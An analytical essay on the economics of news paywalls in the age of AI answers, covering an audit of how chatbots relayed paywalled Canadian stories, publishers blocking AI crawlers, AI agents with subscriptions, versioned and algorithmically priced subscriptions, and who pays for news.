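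A site with a registration wall also has to make up the revenue from the visits it loses. If the wall turns away 20% of visits, the site must earn 25% more from each remaining visit to break even. If it turns away half, the site must earn twice as much from each. Better-targeted advertising might raise revenue per visit by 25% but seems unlikely to double it, so a strict registration wall depends on enough registered readers eventually subscribing.

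Other publishers have decided that their paywalls cost too much. Gannett, which had tested hard walls in 2010, began putting fewer articles behind its paywall in late 2022 to raise advertising revenue, according to Axios. The Atlantic replaced a blanket wall with an adjustable one soon afterwards. In 2022 the Chicago Sun-Times, newly acquired by a public media organisation, dropped its paywall and asked readers for only an email address, according to Techdirt's *Chicago Sun-Times Kills Its Paywall; Makes Its Content Free For Everyone*. It hoped some of those readers would become donors.

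The Salt Lake Tribune, a nonprofit newspaper in Utah, chose to drop its paywall in 2026, when AI summaries were already common. Advertising had supplied about 9.6% of its revenue the year before, so even doubling it would have added less than a tenth to the total. Press Gazette reports that the newspaper first raised $2.6 million in donations, which matched its average annual income from digital subscriptions. It expected to lose subscribers at first and hoped that wider access would eventually bring in more members. The decision is consistent with the rule because advertising alone could not have replaced the subscriptions, and donors made up the difference.

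Dropping a paywall may not bring back the readers it drove away, a conclusion that also appears in the title of a JOP Blog article, *Making Local News Free to Read Does Not Increase Readership* (July 2026). People who have found another source, or lost the habit of reading local news, may not notice that the newspaper is free again. The publisher could then lose subscription income without regaining much advertising.

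## Does a paywall still keep the news in?

In February 2026 the Toronto Star reported, in an article only subscribers could read, that a condominium project at a Toronto-area mall had fallen through. The fourth step of the argument is that charging keeps people who do not pay away from the reporting, but in this case they could still learn the article's main fact from Toronto Life, which covered the cancellation for free.

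### Facts, wording and depth

A paywall might protect an article's facts, its wording, or the depth and speed of its reporting. The facts get past the paywall first because they fit into a sentence, copyright does not cover them, and rivals often repeat them within minutes.

An AI system that searches the web needs only one free source for a fact. Suppose a fact appears at 22 publishers, the average for cited news facts, and each has an 80% chance of keeping it behind a hard paywall. The chance that all 22 keep it there is under 1%. If only two publishers have the fact, the chance is 64%. This calculation assumes that publishers decide independently, which they don't, but it shows why the number of newsrooms covering a story can matter more than how strict any one paywall is.

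An article's wording is easier to protect than the news it reports, because a rival must either rewrite the article or risk a lawsuit for copying it. Wording matters more in an essay than in a report of a resignation.

In-depth reporting is harder to reproduce outside a paywall because it contains so much detail. A summary of the 35,000-word prison investigation in Mother Jones could give the main findings but little of the evidence for them. Speed protects a publisher only until its rivals report the same news. A few minutes' lead may be worth a lot to a bond trader, but most readers of general news would not pay for it.

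### What AI models told people about paywalled stories

*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), from McGill University in Montreal, is the most direct test. The researchers asked the cheaper versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with web search switched on, about 140 Canadian articles published in February 2026. They chose 20 articles from each of seven outlets, favouring long ones with original reporting. CBC News, Radio-Canada and the Canadian Press were free. The Toronto Star, the Montreal Gazette, the National Post and The Logic, a specialist publication on technology and business policy, had paywalls.

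The researchers asked each model six questions about each article, which produced 3,360 answers. Some questions mentioned only the general topic, some included details from the article and some named the outlet. Each kind had two versions, one with a request for sources and one without. The main comparison used the 560 answers to general questions without that request, because most people use chatbots that way. Another AI model compared each answer with the original article and classified it as covering the article's own findings or only the topic.

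At least some of the distinctive reporting appeared in 64% of the 320 answers about paywalled articles and 70% of the 240 answers about free ones. Chance could easily explain a six-point gap in samples of this size, but the true gap could also be 14 points or more, especially as four answers about the same article are not independent. The audit is therefore good evidence that a paywall does not stop AI models from covering a story, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference.

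Most of these answers conveyed only part of the article. Across free and paywalled outlets, 57% of answers gave some of the findings in other words, 8% paraphrased the article closely and fewer than 2% reproduced passages word for word. The answers probably left out much of the articles' depth, since an answer could count as covering an article if it gave only a few of its findings. About half of the answers that covered the reporting also differed from the article in some way, though this includes answers that accurately followed another outlet's account.

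The audit provides little evidence about speed, because Bridgman and Owen questioned the models on 27 and 28 February, when rivals had already had up to four weeks to repeat some of the stories.

The questions also helped the models, because the researchers wrote them from the articles. One asked what was happening with malls and condominium development in the Toronto area, which someone who had not heard about the cancelled project might never have thought to ask. A publisher's free headline may be enough to prompt the question, but people who never ask will not get the facts from a chatbot, and most people still don't use chatbots regularly for news.

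The models did better at linking to Canadian news than at naming it.

| Model | Covered distinctive reporting | Linked to a Canadian news site |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81% | 69% |
| Claude | 72% | 66% |
| Grok | 59% | 45% |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 29% |

On average, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. The link did not have to lead to the outlet that wrote the article, so even these figures overstate how much credit went to the newsroom that did the reporting. When the question named the outlet and asked for sources, the models named it in 74% to 97% of answers. They can evidently give credit, but usually don't unless asked. This hurts a paywalled newspaper beyond the lost visit, because a reader who never learns who broke the story has no reason to think of subscribing.

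### Did the models read the closed pages?

A model could cover a paywalled story by reading a free account of it or the paywalled article itself. Bridgman and Owen think models relied on free accounts for most stories, because news agencies, aggregators and social media spread the same information. But the technical records of some answers cited the web addresses of paywalled articles, including some at specialist outlets with hard paywalls, and reproduced a good deal of their text.

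That does not prove that an AI company's software got behind a paywall. The text might have come from a stored copy or another website, and the researchers say they cannot tell which. A cited address is weak evidence by itself, since publishers usually leave a headline and a few lines open to everyone. Long verbatim passages, which were rare, are stronger evidence that a full copy was available somewhere. A publisher could investigate by comparing the answers with its own server records, or by asking the AI about an exclusive story within minutes of publication, before any free version exists.

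When the researchers tried five of the questions on the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude websites, the results pointed the other way. Two of the questions were about paywalled articles, one in the Toronto Star and one in The Logic, and neither chatbot reproduced the distinctive reporting from either article. Claude did find the mall cancellation, but credited it to Toronto Life. Neither chatbot found the Radio-Canada article, although it was free. Two paywalled articles are far too few to overturn the main result, but they are a reason not to assume that chatbots can reproduce everything behind a paywall.

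The audit also tested models on 2,267 prominent Canadian stories with web search switched off. When a story was old enough to be in a model's training data, 74% of answers showed at least partial knowledge of it, and 92% of those gave no source. This is weak evidence about paywalls, because the researchers had picked the stories with the widest coverage and the most social media attention. No part of the audit covered Google's AI Overviews.

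### Publishers that turned AI crawlers away

Publishers can also try to block AI systems directly. The simplest method is to add a few lines to robots.txt, a public file on a website that specifies which pages crawlers may fetch, though crawlers can ignore it. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman studied the effects of this method using 30 of the largest news sites, including those of the New York Times, the BBC and Fox News.

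About three-quarters of these publishers blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, starting in mid-2023. The share blocking AI crawlers was below 60% among the 500 largest news sites and below 10% among leading retailers, which presumably want chatbots to have information about their products.

Publishers started blocking at different times, so Zhao and Berman could compare those that had blocked with those that had not yet blocked or never did. They thought blocking might either protect a site's visits or reduce them. In the six weeks after blocking, visits fell by about 7% relative to the other sites.

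| Source of the traffic data | Estimated change in weekly visits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb (all visits) | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush (tries to filter out automated visits) | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore (households that share their browsing) | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

On its own, the fall in the first row could be entirely due to departing crawlers. The Comscore panel records people, so it is the best guide to lost readers, but it is the least precise of the three and its result is compatible with no loss. An alternative statistical method put the loss in the Comscore data at under 2%. The average effect is probably negative, but the evidence doesn't establish that a publisher loses 7% of its human readers by blocking.

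Zhao and Berman checked several other explanations. Publishers had not been losing visits unusually fast just before they blocked, and repeating the analysis with randomly chosen dates did not produce a similar fall. Of the 24 sites that blocked, 19 made no other change to the file around that time. That check could miss a publisher that tightened its paywall in the same weeks, because paywall rules for human readers are usually set elsewhere.

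It is also unclear how blocking would reduce visits. The paper suggests that chatbots mention a blocked publisher less often, so fewer people think of going to its site. But in 2023 few chatbots could look up current news and few people got news from them, and blocking a crawler does not remove articles from a model that a company has already trained. A change in chatbots' answers therefore seems unlikely to have reduced visits to large newspapers by 7% within six weeks. Either the loss has some other cause or the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

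After about 20 weeks, the estimated loss was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. There was also no clear effect at smaller sites, and the estimate was slightly positive for those ranked 101st to 500th.

The study ends in May 2024, just as AI Overviews arrived, and blocking might have a different effect now. More people use AI for news, so a publisher missing from the answers could lose more readers. But those answers also replace more visits than they used to, so keeping articles out of them could prevent the loss of more visits. The study cannot show which effect is larger. Some publishers had already removed their blocks by 2024, and Digiday has reported that search specialists at one publisher asked colleagues not to block after seeing more visits from chatbots.

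### Harder-to-copy pages and newsroom jobs

Zhao and Berman also looked at how publishers changed their sites. Compared with 100 large retail sites, news pages gained 68% more interactive elements, such as buttons and forms, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Components for advertising and tracking readers grew by 50%. The news sites did not publish more text. The number of article sections per page fell by an estimated 31%, though that estimate is statistically uncertain, and the number of article pages seems to have declined moderately.

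The paper interprets this as a move towards material that AI cannot easily reproduce. An interactive election map, for example, loses most of its value as a paragraph of text. But the software counted pieces of web code, so a sign-up form or an extra advertising slot counted as much as a map. News pages also did not add pictures and video reliably faster than shops did. Sites that used more of one type of image had somewhat better traffic, but the images may not be the reason, since the study covered only 30 sites and was not an experiment.

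After the pandemic, publishers advertised fewer jobs overall, but advertisements for writers, editors and similar roles declined more slowly, so their share held steady or rose. The estimated difference was about 7.6 advertisements per publisher each month. These figures count vacancies, not people in jobs, so a newsroom that advertises ten posts may be replacing ten people who left. Still, up to mid-2024 there was no sign that large publishers had given up on original work because AI could repeat it.

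### From requests to enforcement

Since then many publishers have stopped relying on requests that crawlers stay away. News UK, which owns The Times and The Sun, at first blocked a list of AI crawlers and now allows only those on an approved list. About a fifth of its traffic over six months was not human, and it was blocking 6% of all traffic as malicious (Tobitt, 2026, *Fifth of News UK website traffic was 'non-human' in past six months*). Across the sites served by Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, automated requests overtook human ones in May 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*). Not all of these automated requests come from AI companies.

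In *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026), a Financial Times executive describes a trial account that tried to open about a million articles in eight hours, or roughly 35 a second. A person reading 20 articles a day would need about 137 years to read that many. People Inc., the American publisher of People and Investopedia, told Pachal that tens of thousands of bots try to collect its articles every day and that it blocks all but 38 of them.

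Even so, Pachal (2026) also reports in *Publishers are fighting the wrong battle against AI* that People Inc. admits it cannot block every unauthorised bot. The company's chief innovation officer, Jonathan Roberts, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic declare their crawlers openly, so the problem lies largely with other companies, some of which resell what they collect. A small newspaper without People Inc.'s engineers will presumably block fewer bots. Even perfect blocking would protect only the publisher's own page. Toronto Life's free account of the mall cancellation would still be available if the Star blocked every bot from its article.

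Blocking may be more useful as a bargaining position. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers at Press Gazette US conference agree blocking is best strategy*, reports that one message at a March 2026 conference of American publishers was to block AI training crawlers to prepare for deals. Le Monde has taken this approach since 2023. It blocks nearly all bots unless their owners have signed a contract, as OpenAI, Meta and Perplexity have. Tobin (2026), in *How Le Monde is 'fiercely defending' journalism from bad bots*, reports that these deals have brought significant new income, both from the AI companies and from new subscribers who arrive through their products. But Le Monde is famous and has 665,000 digital subscribers, whereas an AI company can probably do without a small regional paper.

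Stricter barriers also shut out people and organisations that don't harm publishers. Techdirt, citing a count by Nieman Lab, reported in June 2026 that more than 340 American local news sites were limiting access by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves old web pages. Publishers fear that AI companies will collect their articles from the archive instead. If one of those papers later closes, its reporting may be hard to find, even for former subscribers.

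Journalists use crawlers too. In September 2026 more than 300 media representatives went to the US Congress to support the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would require anyone using a bot to visit a website to state who they are and why they want the information. Bailey and Vartanian (2026) argue in *Breaking the Open Web Won’t Stop the Bad Bots* that this would damage investigative reporting. They cite a Wall Street Journal investigation that used automated collection to examine more than 31,000 financial disclosures by 12,000 senior officials, and found that nearly a quarter of federal officials had traded stock in industries their agencies regulated. An agency that knew what the reporters were looking for might have been slower to provide it.

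### An AI agent with a subscription

Publishers have so far mostly treated automated visitors as outsiders. But an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, could be visiting for someone who has already paid. Paul Laleu, Le Monde's chief technology officer, raised this possibility in June 2026 in Digiday's *Le Monde blocked the bots*. The newspaper's rule of "no deal, no crawl" could block a subscriber's own assistant along with other bots.

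Laleu would like an assistant to be able to tell Le Monde which subscriber it is fetching an article for. The newspaper would check the claim, much as a website checks a login, and then decide what to send. The technical standards for this are at an early stage. The Economist and others are also testing ways for AI assistants to use their reporting without bypassing their paywalls. People Inc. is preparing separate feeds of clean article text for AI partners (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *People Inc. builds custom APIs for AI agents*).

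If Le Monde blocks AI assistants, a subscriber who gets all their news through one receives nothing for their money. The assistant will use free sources instead, and the subscriber may reasonably cancel. If Le Monde lets the assistant in, the subscriber keeps access but may never open the newspaper's site or app. They would see no advertisements there and would be less likely to come across articles they would not have thought to look for. An assistant that combined Le Monde with five free sources might also not make clear which parts came from Le Monde, leaving the subscriber with little idea of what the subscription had added when it came up for renewal.

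The publisher also has to distinguish an assistant serving one reader from software collecting the whole archive, as the trial account at the Financial Times seems to have done. A limit on the number of articles would catch the extreme cases, but a contract would still have to settle what happens to an article afterwards, such as whether the AI company could keep it and use it to answer someone who has not paid.

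More than three-quarters of news executives expect apps that gather news for their users to have a large effect on publishers, according to *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). Open standards could let publishers set terms for these apps and learn what their users ask about, but only if AI companies adopt them. CJR notes that companies kept scraping Wikipedia for free for years after it offered them a paid feed. Le Monde has a more limited solution, a Perplexity tool on its own site that answers readers' questions using only the newspaper's reporting.

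### The cost of a leak

Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month. One subscriber gets $5 of value from the facts and $7 from everything else, including the depth, the writing and the puzzles. Another gets $2 from the facts and $10 from the rest. Both pay because the subscription is worth $12 to each of them. Now suppose AI answers give away 64% of the value of the facts, the audit's figure for paywalled stories. The subscription is then worth $8.80 to the first subscriber, who cancels, and $10.72 to the second, who stays.

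In the earlier example of a site with 1,000 potential subscribers, after summaries had cut its visits by 30%, charging made sense only if more than 840 of them subscribed. If more than 160 resembled the first subscriber, a leak of this size would make the paywall a mistake. The third step of the argument would then fail because the fourth had failed, and the site would have to rely again on advertising revenue that was already too low.

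A tighter paywall would keep the first subscriber and shut out everyone else more completely. How much those people lose depends on what the publisher would otherwise have done. In the example based on Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, a free publisher produced 75 reports and one with subscriptions produced 90. If the substance of 64% of the paywalled reports got out, it would reach people who didn't pay for about 58 reports. That is fewer than the free publisher's 75, but much better than nothing if the free publisher would have closed. The 64% is a high estimate because it includes answers that conveyed only part of an article.

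Publishers can partly escape the dilemma by selling the parts of a story that are least likely to spread outside the paywall. If the second subscriber is typical, a newspaper can let the main facts circulate for free and still charge for the full account. This is roughly what already happens with a big national story, because many newsrooms repeat the facts, and in that case the fourth step is weak. People who don't pay still learn that the minister has resigned, though they miss the evidence and the explanation.

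A paywall is much more likely to keep the news in when the reporting is exclusive. Bridgman and Owen argue that paywalls work only where an outlet's journalism has no free substitute, although their sample is too small to confirm this for individual outlets. A town's only newspaper, for example, may be the only outlet to send a reporter to a planning meeting. If it puts the story behind a paywall and no one repeats it, a chatbot has no free version to find, and residents who don't subscribe may not know to ask about it.

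## How segmented subscriptions divide readers

Segmentation means offering different readers different prices or versions of the same news. A town's only newspaper, for example, can charge some residents less or sell them a smaller version, rather than charge everyone the full price or give its reporting away. Segmentation can give more people access without losing the income from those who already pay, but it can also price out people who could afford the news before.

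### Price discrimination and versioning

Price discrimination means charging people different prices for the same thing when the difference doesn't reflect a difference in cost, as with a student discount. The seller needs a way to find out who would pay more, and MacKie Mason describes two in lecture notes from the University of Michigan. The seller can use a trait it can observe, such as being a student or a pensioner, or it can offer everyone a menu and let buyers sort themselves by what they choose. Economists call the second method versioning when the items on the menu differ in quality or features.

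Suppose 10,000 people might subscribe to a newspaper: 1,500 would pay up to $20 a month, 3,000 up to $5 and 5,500 up to $1. If the publisher has to set a single price, it will choose $20, which brings in $30,000 a month. A price of $5 would triple the number of subscribers but bring in only $22,500, and a price of $1 would bring in $10,000. If the publisher can offer $5 to the second group alone, it gains 3,000 subscribers while the first group still pays $20.

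Another newspaper can divide its readers into two groups, perhaps by where they live. Group A contains 1,000 people who would pay $20 and 500 who would pay $5. Group B contains 4,000 people who would pay $5. If the publisher sets a single price, it earns the most at $5, and everyone subscribes. If it sets a separate price for each group, it charges group A $20 and group B $5. The 500 people in group A who would pay only $5 then lose access, although people in group B can still subscribe at that price.

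| Newspaper | Prices | Subscribers | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, one price | $20 | 1,500 | $30,000 |
| First, two prices | $20 and $5 | 4,500 | $45,000 |
| Second, one price | $5 | 5,500 | $27,500 |
| Second, two prices | $20 and $5 | 5,000 | $40,000 |

Whether segmented subscriptions widen access depends on what the publisher would charge if it had to set a single price for everyone. If that price would be too high for most people, the extra prices are mostly discounts and access widens, but if it would already be low, they are mostly increases and access narrows. In between, access widens if more people gain an affordable price than lose one.

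Charging different groups different prices can also leave the total number of subscribers unchanged. *Welfare‐increasing third‐degree price discrimination* recounts a 1920 result by the economist Arthur Pigou, who assumed that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Suppose a newspaper would have 1,000 − 100*p* subscribers in one district at a price of *p* dollars, and 600 − 100*p* in another. Its best single price is $4, which attracts 600 and 200 subscribers. Its best separate prices are $5 and $3, which attract 500 and 300. The total is 800 either way, but with separate prices, 100 people who were willing to pay $4 to $5 lose the newspaper and 100 who were willing to pay $3 to $4 gain it. Economists usually count this as a loss because they measure the newspaper's value by what people would pay, but someone with little money may offer only $3 for news they need badly.

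Most newspapers probably resemble the first example when they offer discounts to people who have never subscribed. Few people pay for online news, so the usual prices already exclude nearly everyone. The second example better describes what happens when a newspaper raises the price for some existing subscribers.

### Introductory and student rates

The Boston Globe began charging about $1 a day for digital access in 2015. Three years later it tried an introductory offer of $1 and sold thousands of subscriptions within a few days, compared with about 150 on a normal day, according to Digital Content Next. Tameez (2026), in *The subscription cyclone that swept the world started with a $1 bet*, quotes a retrospective by Greg Piechota of the International News Media Association, who thinks the more important discovery was that the buyers kept paying. However, the newspaper that Martin and colleagues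 studied lost about half of its new subscribers within a month after their offers ended.

Such offers are now common. Tetley and Mateer, of the pricing consultancy Mather Economics, studied 86 news brands in the second quarter of 2025, and all of them used discounts of 90% or more. Some introductory offers last a year or longer. The Globe was among the first in North America to sell a six-month subscription for $1, compared with about $180 at full price.

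But these discounts depend on whether someone is new, rather than on what they can afford. A well-paid newcomer pays $1 while a pensioner who has subscribed for a decade pays full price. The New York Times earned an average of $9.72 per digital subscriber in the last quarter of 2025, up from a year earlier. Its chief financial officer, quoted by Digiday, said the increase came from moving people off promotional prices and raising prices for some long-standing subscribers. Introductory offers therefore widen access only temporarily, except for readers willing to cancel and wait for another offer.

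Student and senior discounts follow income a little more closely, and the publisher only needs proof of enrolment or age. Readers who qualify get the same newspaper as everyone else, but the discounts don't help a 40-year-old on a low wage.

### Cheaper versions, and what they leave out

Le Monde sells an English edition from €2.50 a month in the first year. *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive* (Brooker, 2026) reports that its digital subscribers pay an average of €12. The English edition carries about 30% of Le Monde's articles, translated by AI and edited by journalists, and has no reporting of its own. The Audiencers' *Inside Le Monde in English* reports that the edition is profitable and has about 16,000 subscribers, half of them in the United States.

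Le Monde presents it as a "second read" for people who probably already subscribe to a newspaper in their own country, so it gives these readers a French view of the world but probably reaches few people who pay for no news. The Economist has targeted younger people instead with its Economist Play tier, which Digiday's *Media Briefing* described in July 2026. The tier offers only audio and video and costs about $15 a month in some markets, roughly $10 less than full access.

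Both are thinner than the full product, and publishers have a reason to keep them that way even when adding more articles would cost nothing. In the first example, suppose the newspaper can't tell the groups apart, so it sells a thin edition to anyone who wants one. The thin edition is worth $6 a month to the 1,500 keenest readers and $4 to the next 3,000. If it sells for $4, the keenest readers would get $2 more in value than they paid. To keep them on the full edition, the publisher has to give them at least the same $2 surplus, so it can charge them no more than $18. It earns $27,000 from them and $12,000 from the thin edition, or $39,000 in total.

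Now suppose the publisher improves the thin edition until it is worth $15 to the keenest readers and $5 to the others. At $5, it is a $10 bargain for the keenest readers, so the publisher has to cut the price of the full edition to $10 to keep them from switching. Total income drops to $30,000, the same as the publisher would earn by selling only the full edition at $20. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, analyses companies that deliberately lower the quality of some of their products to prevent this switching, even though the lower quality saves them nothing.

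*When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* gives a rule for a seller without competitors. Adding a lesser version raises profit if more people would buy it than the full version when each is sold alone at its most profitable price. Here, 4,500 people would buy the first thin edition at that price and 1,500 would buy the full edition, so offering both raises profit.

A publisher will want to leave out of its cheaper tier whatever its best customers would miss most. If that is the crossword and the recipes, subscribers to the cheaper tier still get all the reporting, but if it is investigations and expert analysis, they get roughly the news they could already find for free. Le Monde can avoid part of this problem because few of its French subscribers would swap the full newspaper for a third of it in English, but a newspaper selling two editions in the same language can't rely on that.

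Limiting how many articles people can read may do less harm than limiting which subjects they can read about, as the New York Times found with the free articles in its app. A cheap tier could offer, for example, 20 articles a month from the whole newspaper. Its subscribers would read less, but they could still choose to read investigations.

### Bundles and single articles

In 2025 Le Monde began selling subscriptions together with Spotify and HBO Max. Its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, told Brooker that news subscribers are now a "niche audience" and that he wants to reach other people through products unrelated to news. The New York Times similarly bundles news with its own games and recipes. Digiday reports that it raised the price of its bundle from $25 to $30 in 2025.

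Bundling works best when people value the products differently. Suppose one person would pay $12 a month for news and $3 for music, and another would pay $3 for news and $12 for music. Sold separately, each product earns most at $12, so each person buys one and the sellers take in $24. A bundle at $15 sells to both people and brings in $30. The music lover now gets a newspaper they would not have bought at $12. But someone who would pay only $3 for each product still has neither. Bundles can bring verified news to people who care more about entertainment, provided they have money to spend on it.

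Le Monde has stayed out of bundles such as Cafeyn that give subscribers unlimited reading from many publications, because Dreyfus thinks they make the paper's journalism look free.

Paying for a single article or a single day would suit people who want only a little news. At the prices Gannett tested in 2010, $2 a day or $9.95 a month, day passes were cheaper for anyone who read on four or fewer days a month. But the publisher may collect very little. At 25 cents an article, it needs 40 sales to match one $10 subscription, and a subscriber who reads only ten articles a month could switch and pay $2.50. Buyers also have to pay before they know what the article contains. AI summaries make single articles even harder to sell, because someone who wants one article may only want one fact, which the summary often supplies.

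### Walls set by software

A newspaper can also vary how much each person reads for free without changing its list price, as The Wall Street Journal does. In 2018 the Journal's software used more than 60 signals to estimate how likely each visitor was to subscribe, according to Nieman Lab. The signals included the visitor's device, clicks and location, along with demographic details inferred from the location.

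Computerworld's *How AI powers Wall Street Journal dynamic paywall* explained that the paywall could fairly quickly block the readers most likely to subscribe, while others could read more. People in the centres of cities such as New York and San Francisco were generally more likely to subscribe, so software of this kind may give more free articles to people in poorer places. That would benefit those readers, although the newspaper would be doing it to win them as customers and could stop if it didn't work.

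The New York Times says its paywall system uses only data on how people engage with its journalism, with no demographic information (VentureBeat's *How machine learning helps the New York Times power its paywall*). This reduces the risk of treating people differently by race or neighbourhood, but it doesn't protect a keen reader with little money, because someone who opens the newspaper every morning looks like a promising customer whatever their income.

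### Prices set by software

In March 2026 some Washington Post subscribers received renewal notices with a line at the bottom: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The previous year, New York had begun requiring companies to disclose this. In *The Washington Post Is Using Reader Data to Set Subscription Prices* (2026), Washingtonian reported that it had asked the newspaper how it chose the prices. The Post pointed to an article about its software for setting the number of free articles, but that article did not explain the prices.

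Subscribers then compared their prices. One said their renewal had risen from $170 to $260, while another had a $60 deal, according to a lawsuit that readers filed in June (Courthouse News' *Washington Post hit with class action over ‘surveillance pricing’ scheme*). At NJ.com, three readers reported annual renewals of $130, $145 and $175. Straight Arrow News' *How companies are using AI to set individual prices*, which draws on reporting by Nieman Lab, reports that Wired and Hearst's newspapers consider how long people have subscribed and how much they read.

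These examples show that prices differ, but they are poor evidence of who pays more. NJ.com has a basic subscription from $100 and a premium one at $200, so the three readers may not have been buying the same thing. Other readers may have been at different stages between an introductory offer and the full price. Luca Cian, a marketing professor, told Washingtonian that a publisher might charge more to heavy readers, iPhone owners and people in areas with expensive houses, but he had no firsthand knowledge of the Post's system. A better test would be to open many accounts with the same reading history and vary only the location or device.

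If the second newspaper in the earlier example had software that could recognise the 500 people in group A who would pay only $5, it could offer them that price and earn $42,500, and nobody would lose access. But if the software misjudges a share *e* of each kind of reader, it will offer $5 to some people who would have paid $20, and $20 to some who will refuse. Group A then brings in 22,500 − 17,500*e* dollars, compared with $20,000 if everyone in the group is charged $20. So the publisher gains from offering two prices only if *e* is below one-seventh, which means the software must be right more than about 86% of the time. With less accurate software, the publisher earns more by charging the whole group $20, which shuts out all 500.

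The fairness and privacy objections are in some tension. To avoid charging people more than they can afford, the software needs more information about their finances, which is the information many readers least want a newspaper to have.

### Objections and the publishers' reply

The Post's readers allege in their lawsuit that the newspaper built profiles from their reading habits, income, location and browsing, and that its privacy policy let it draw on data from other companies owned by Jeff Bezos, including Amazon. They have not yet proved this. Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data Driven Pricing Practices* (2026) describes a wider trade in which data brokers sell such profiles to businesses that use them to set prices. The privacy objection is stronger for news than for groceries, because a list of the articles someone has read can reveal their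 politics or health worries. People who know that their reading affects the price they pay may also read less freely.

Pricing can also discriminate against a group without anyone intending it. Cian gave Washingtonian the example of the Princeton Review, a tutoring company. ProPublica found in 2015 that the company was charging more for the same course in areas with larger Asian populations. Outsiders can rarely check for this at a newspaper, because publishers keep the details of their software secret.

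Publishers answer that personal data mostly helps them give discounts. Matt Lindsay, who runs Mather Economics, told Digiday that targeted discounts go largely to price-sensitive customers, so a ban would be more likely to hurt readers who get discounts than those who pay extra. Jason Kint, the head of Digital Content Next, made a similar point and added that readers who feel overcharged will leave. He thinks publishers should be free to use data they collect on their own sites as long as they are open about it.

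Their argument is plausible for people who would otherwise cancel. In 2022, The Atlantic introduced a system that could lower renewal prices for groups of readers whose behaviour on its site suggested they were likely to leave. But the same system could raise prices for readers who seemed likely to stay. Kint's point that overcharged readers leave is not reassuring either, since those readers are the 500 people in the example. Lindsay and Kint also speak for an industry that profits from the practice. Publishers could settle much of the dispute by releasing figures on how many people pay more than the list price and where they live.

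The New York City Council voted 44–5 in November 2026 to ban the use of personal data to charge people different prices, with fines of up to $1,000 for each violation. Student and veteran discounts are exempt. New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already have similar bans, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). New York State's legislature passed a bill in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November. Under the state bill, publishers could keep introductory offers open to everyone but could not use browsing history to decide who gets a discount.

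A ban would help readers in the second example, where a single price was low enough for everyone. In the first, it would take the $5 offer away from 3,000 people unless the publisher found another way to reach them. The publisher could offer everyone a choice between a full edition and a thin one without using personal data. Laws that protect readers' privacy may therefore encourage publishers to make cheap tiers thinner.

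### News inside paid AI products

Some readers may come to pay an AI company instead of a publisher, or pay both. Dreyfus told Brooker that Le Monde's licensing deals with AI companies allow chatbots to show only a small extract from its articles, so anyone who wants the full story still has to visit Le Monde. He also said that its stories on ChatGPT produce subscriptions 20 times as often as the same stories on Facebook, and 50 times as often as on Google Discover. He gave no underlying rates, so the rate on ChatGPT may still be low.

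Paid AI products could widen or narrow access to a newspaper's reporting, depending on how they connect to the newspaper. Suppose a fifth of people subscribe to the newspaper and a random fifth subscribe to an AI product. If either subscription is enough to get the reporting, 36% of people have access. If they need both, as they might when an AI assistant has to log in to the newspaper for them, only 4% can get the reporting through the AI product. In practice the same people will often buy both, which brings the two figures closer together. If the same fifth bought both, each figure would be 20%, and the AI product would not give anyone new access.

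People who use AI for free may also get worse news than those who pay. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) modelled when an AI company should show advertisements to users who haven't subscribed. The company should include advertisements in an answer only when they bring in more than it would gain in the long run by leaving them out, which helps keep the user and might lead them to subscribe. Competition makes advertisements less attractive to the company, because users can switch to a rival. Subscribers in this model avoid advertisements but don't get more reliable answers.

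Per-use licence fees could give AI companies a reason to reserve licensed reporting for subscribers and answer everyone else from whatever is free on the web. Suppose an answer about the news costs a company 1 cent to produce and earns 2 cents in advertising. If a publisher charges 1.5 cents each time an answer uses its reporting, the company loses half a cent on each licensed answer it gives a free user. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and asks 300 such questions costs it only $7.50. A flat annual fee would remove the reason to exclude free users, because the company would pay the same amount however many of them saw the reporting.

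## What people who do not pay are left with

Most people pay for neither a newspaper nor an AI product. According to the argument's fifth step, nothing else gives them equally reliable news. That is wrong for national news in Britain, because anyone can use the BBC. It is closer to the truth for local news, where most people who lost free access to their newspaper did not find a replacement.

### Who pays

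On average across 20 countries, 17% of people pay for online news, but the share varies widely. The Reuters Institute puts it at 40% in Norway, 32% in Sweden and 10% in the United Kingdom. In an earlier country profile, the institute attributed Norway's lead to a strong reading habit, an innovative industry, long-standing press subsidies and the absence of free newspapers. Even in Norway, the share did not grow in 2026.

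These figures overstate how many people pay a newsroom. They include people who made a one-off donation, got access through a broadband package or had somebody else pay. Only 56% of payers, or roughly one person in ten overall, give money to a traditional news organisation. Others pay digital outlets, individual writers or aggregators, and some of those also do careful reporting.

In the United States, people with more money and education are much more likely to pay for news, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 9,482 adults from March 2025 (Tomasik and Lipka, 2025, *Few Americans pay for news when they encounter paywalls*).

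| American adults | Paid for news in the past year |
|---|---|
| Lowest income group | 8% |
| Highest income group | 30% |
| High school education or less | 9% |
| College graduates | 27% |
| Aged 18–29 | 12% |
| Aged 65 and over | 25% |

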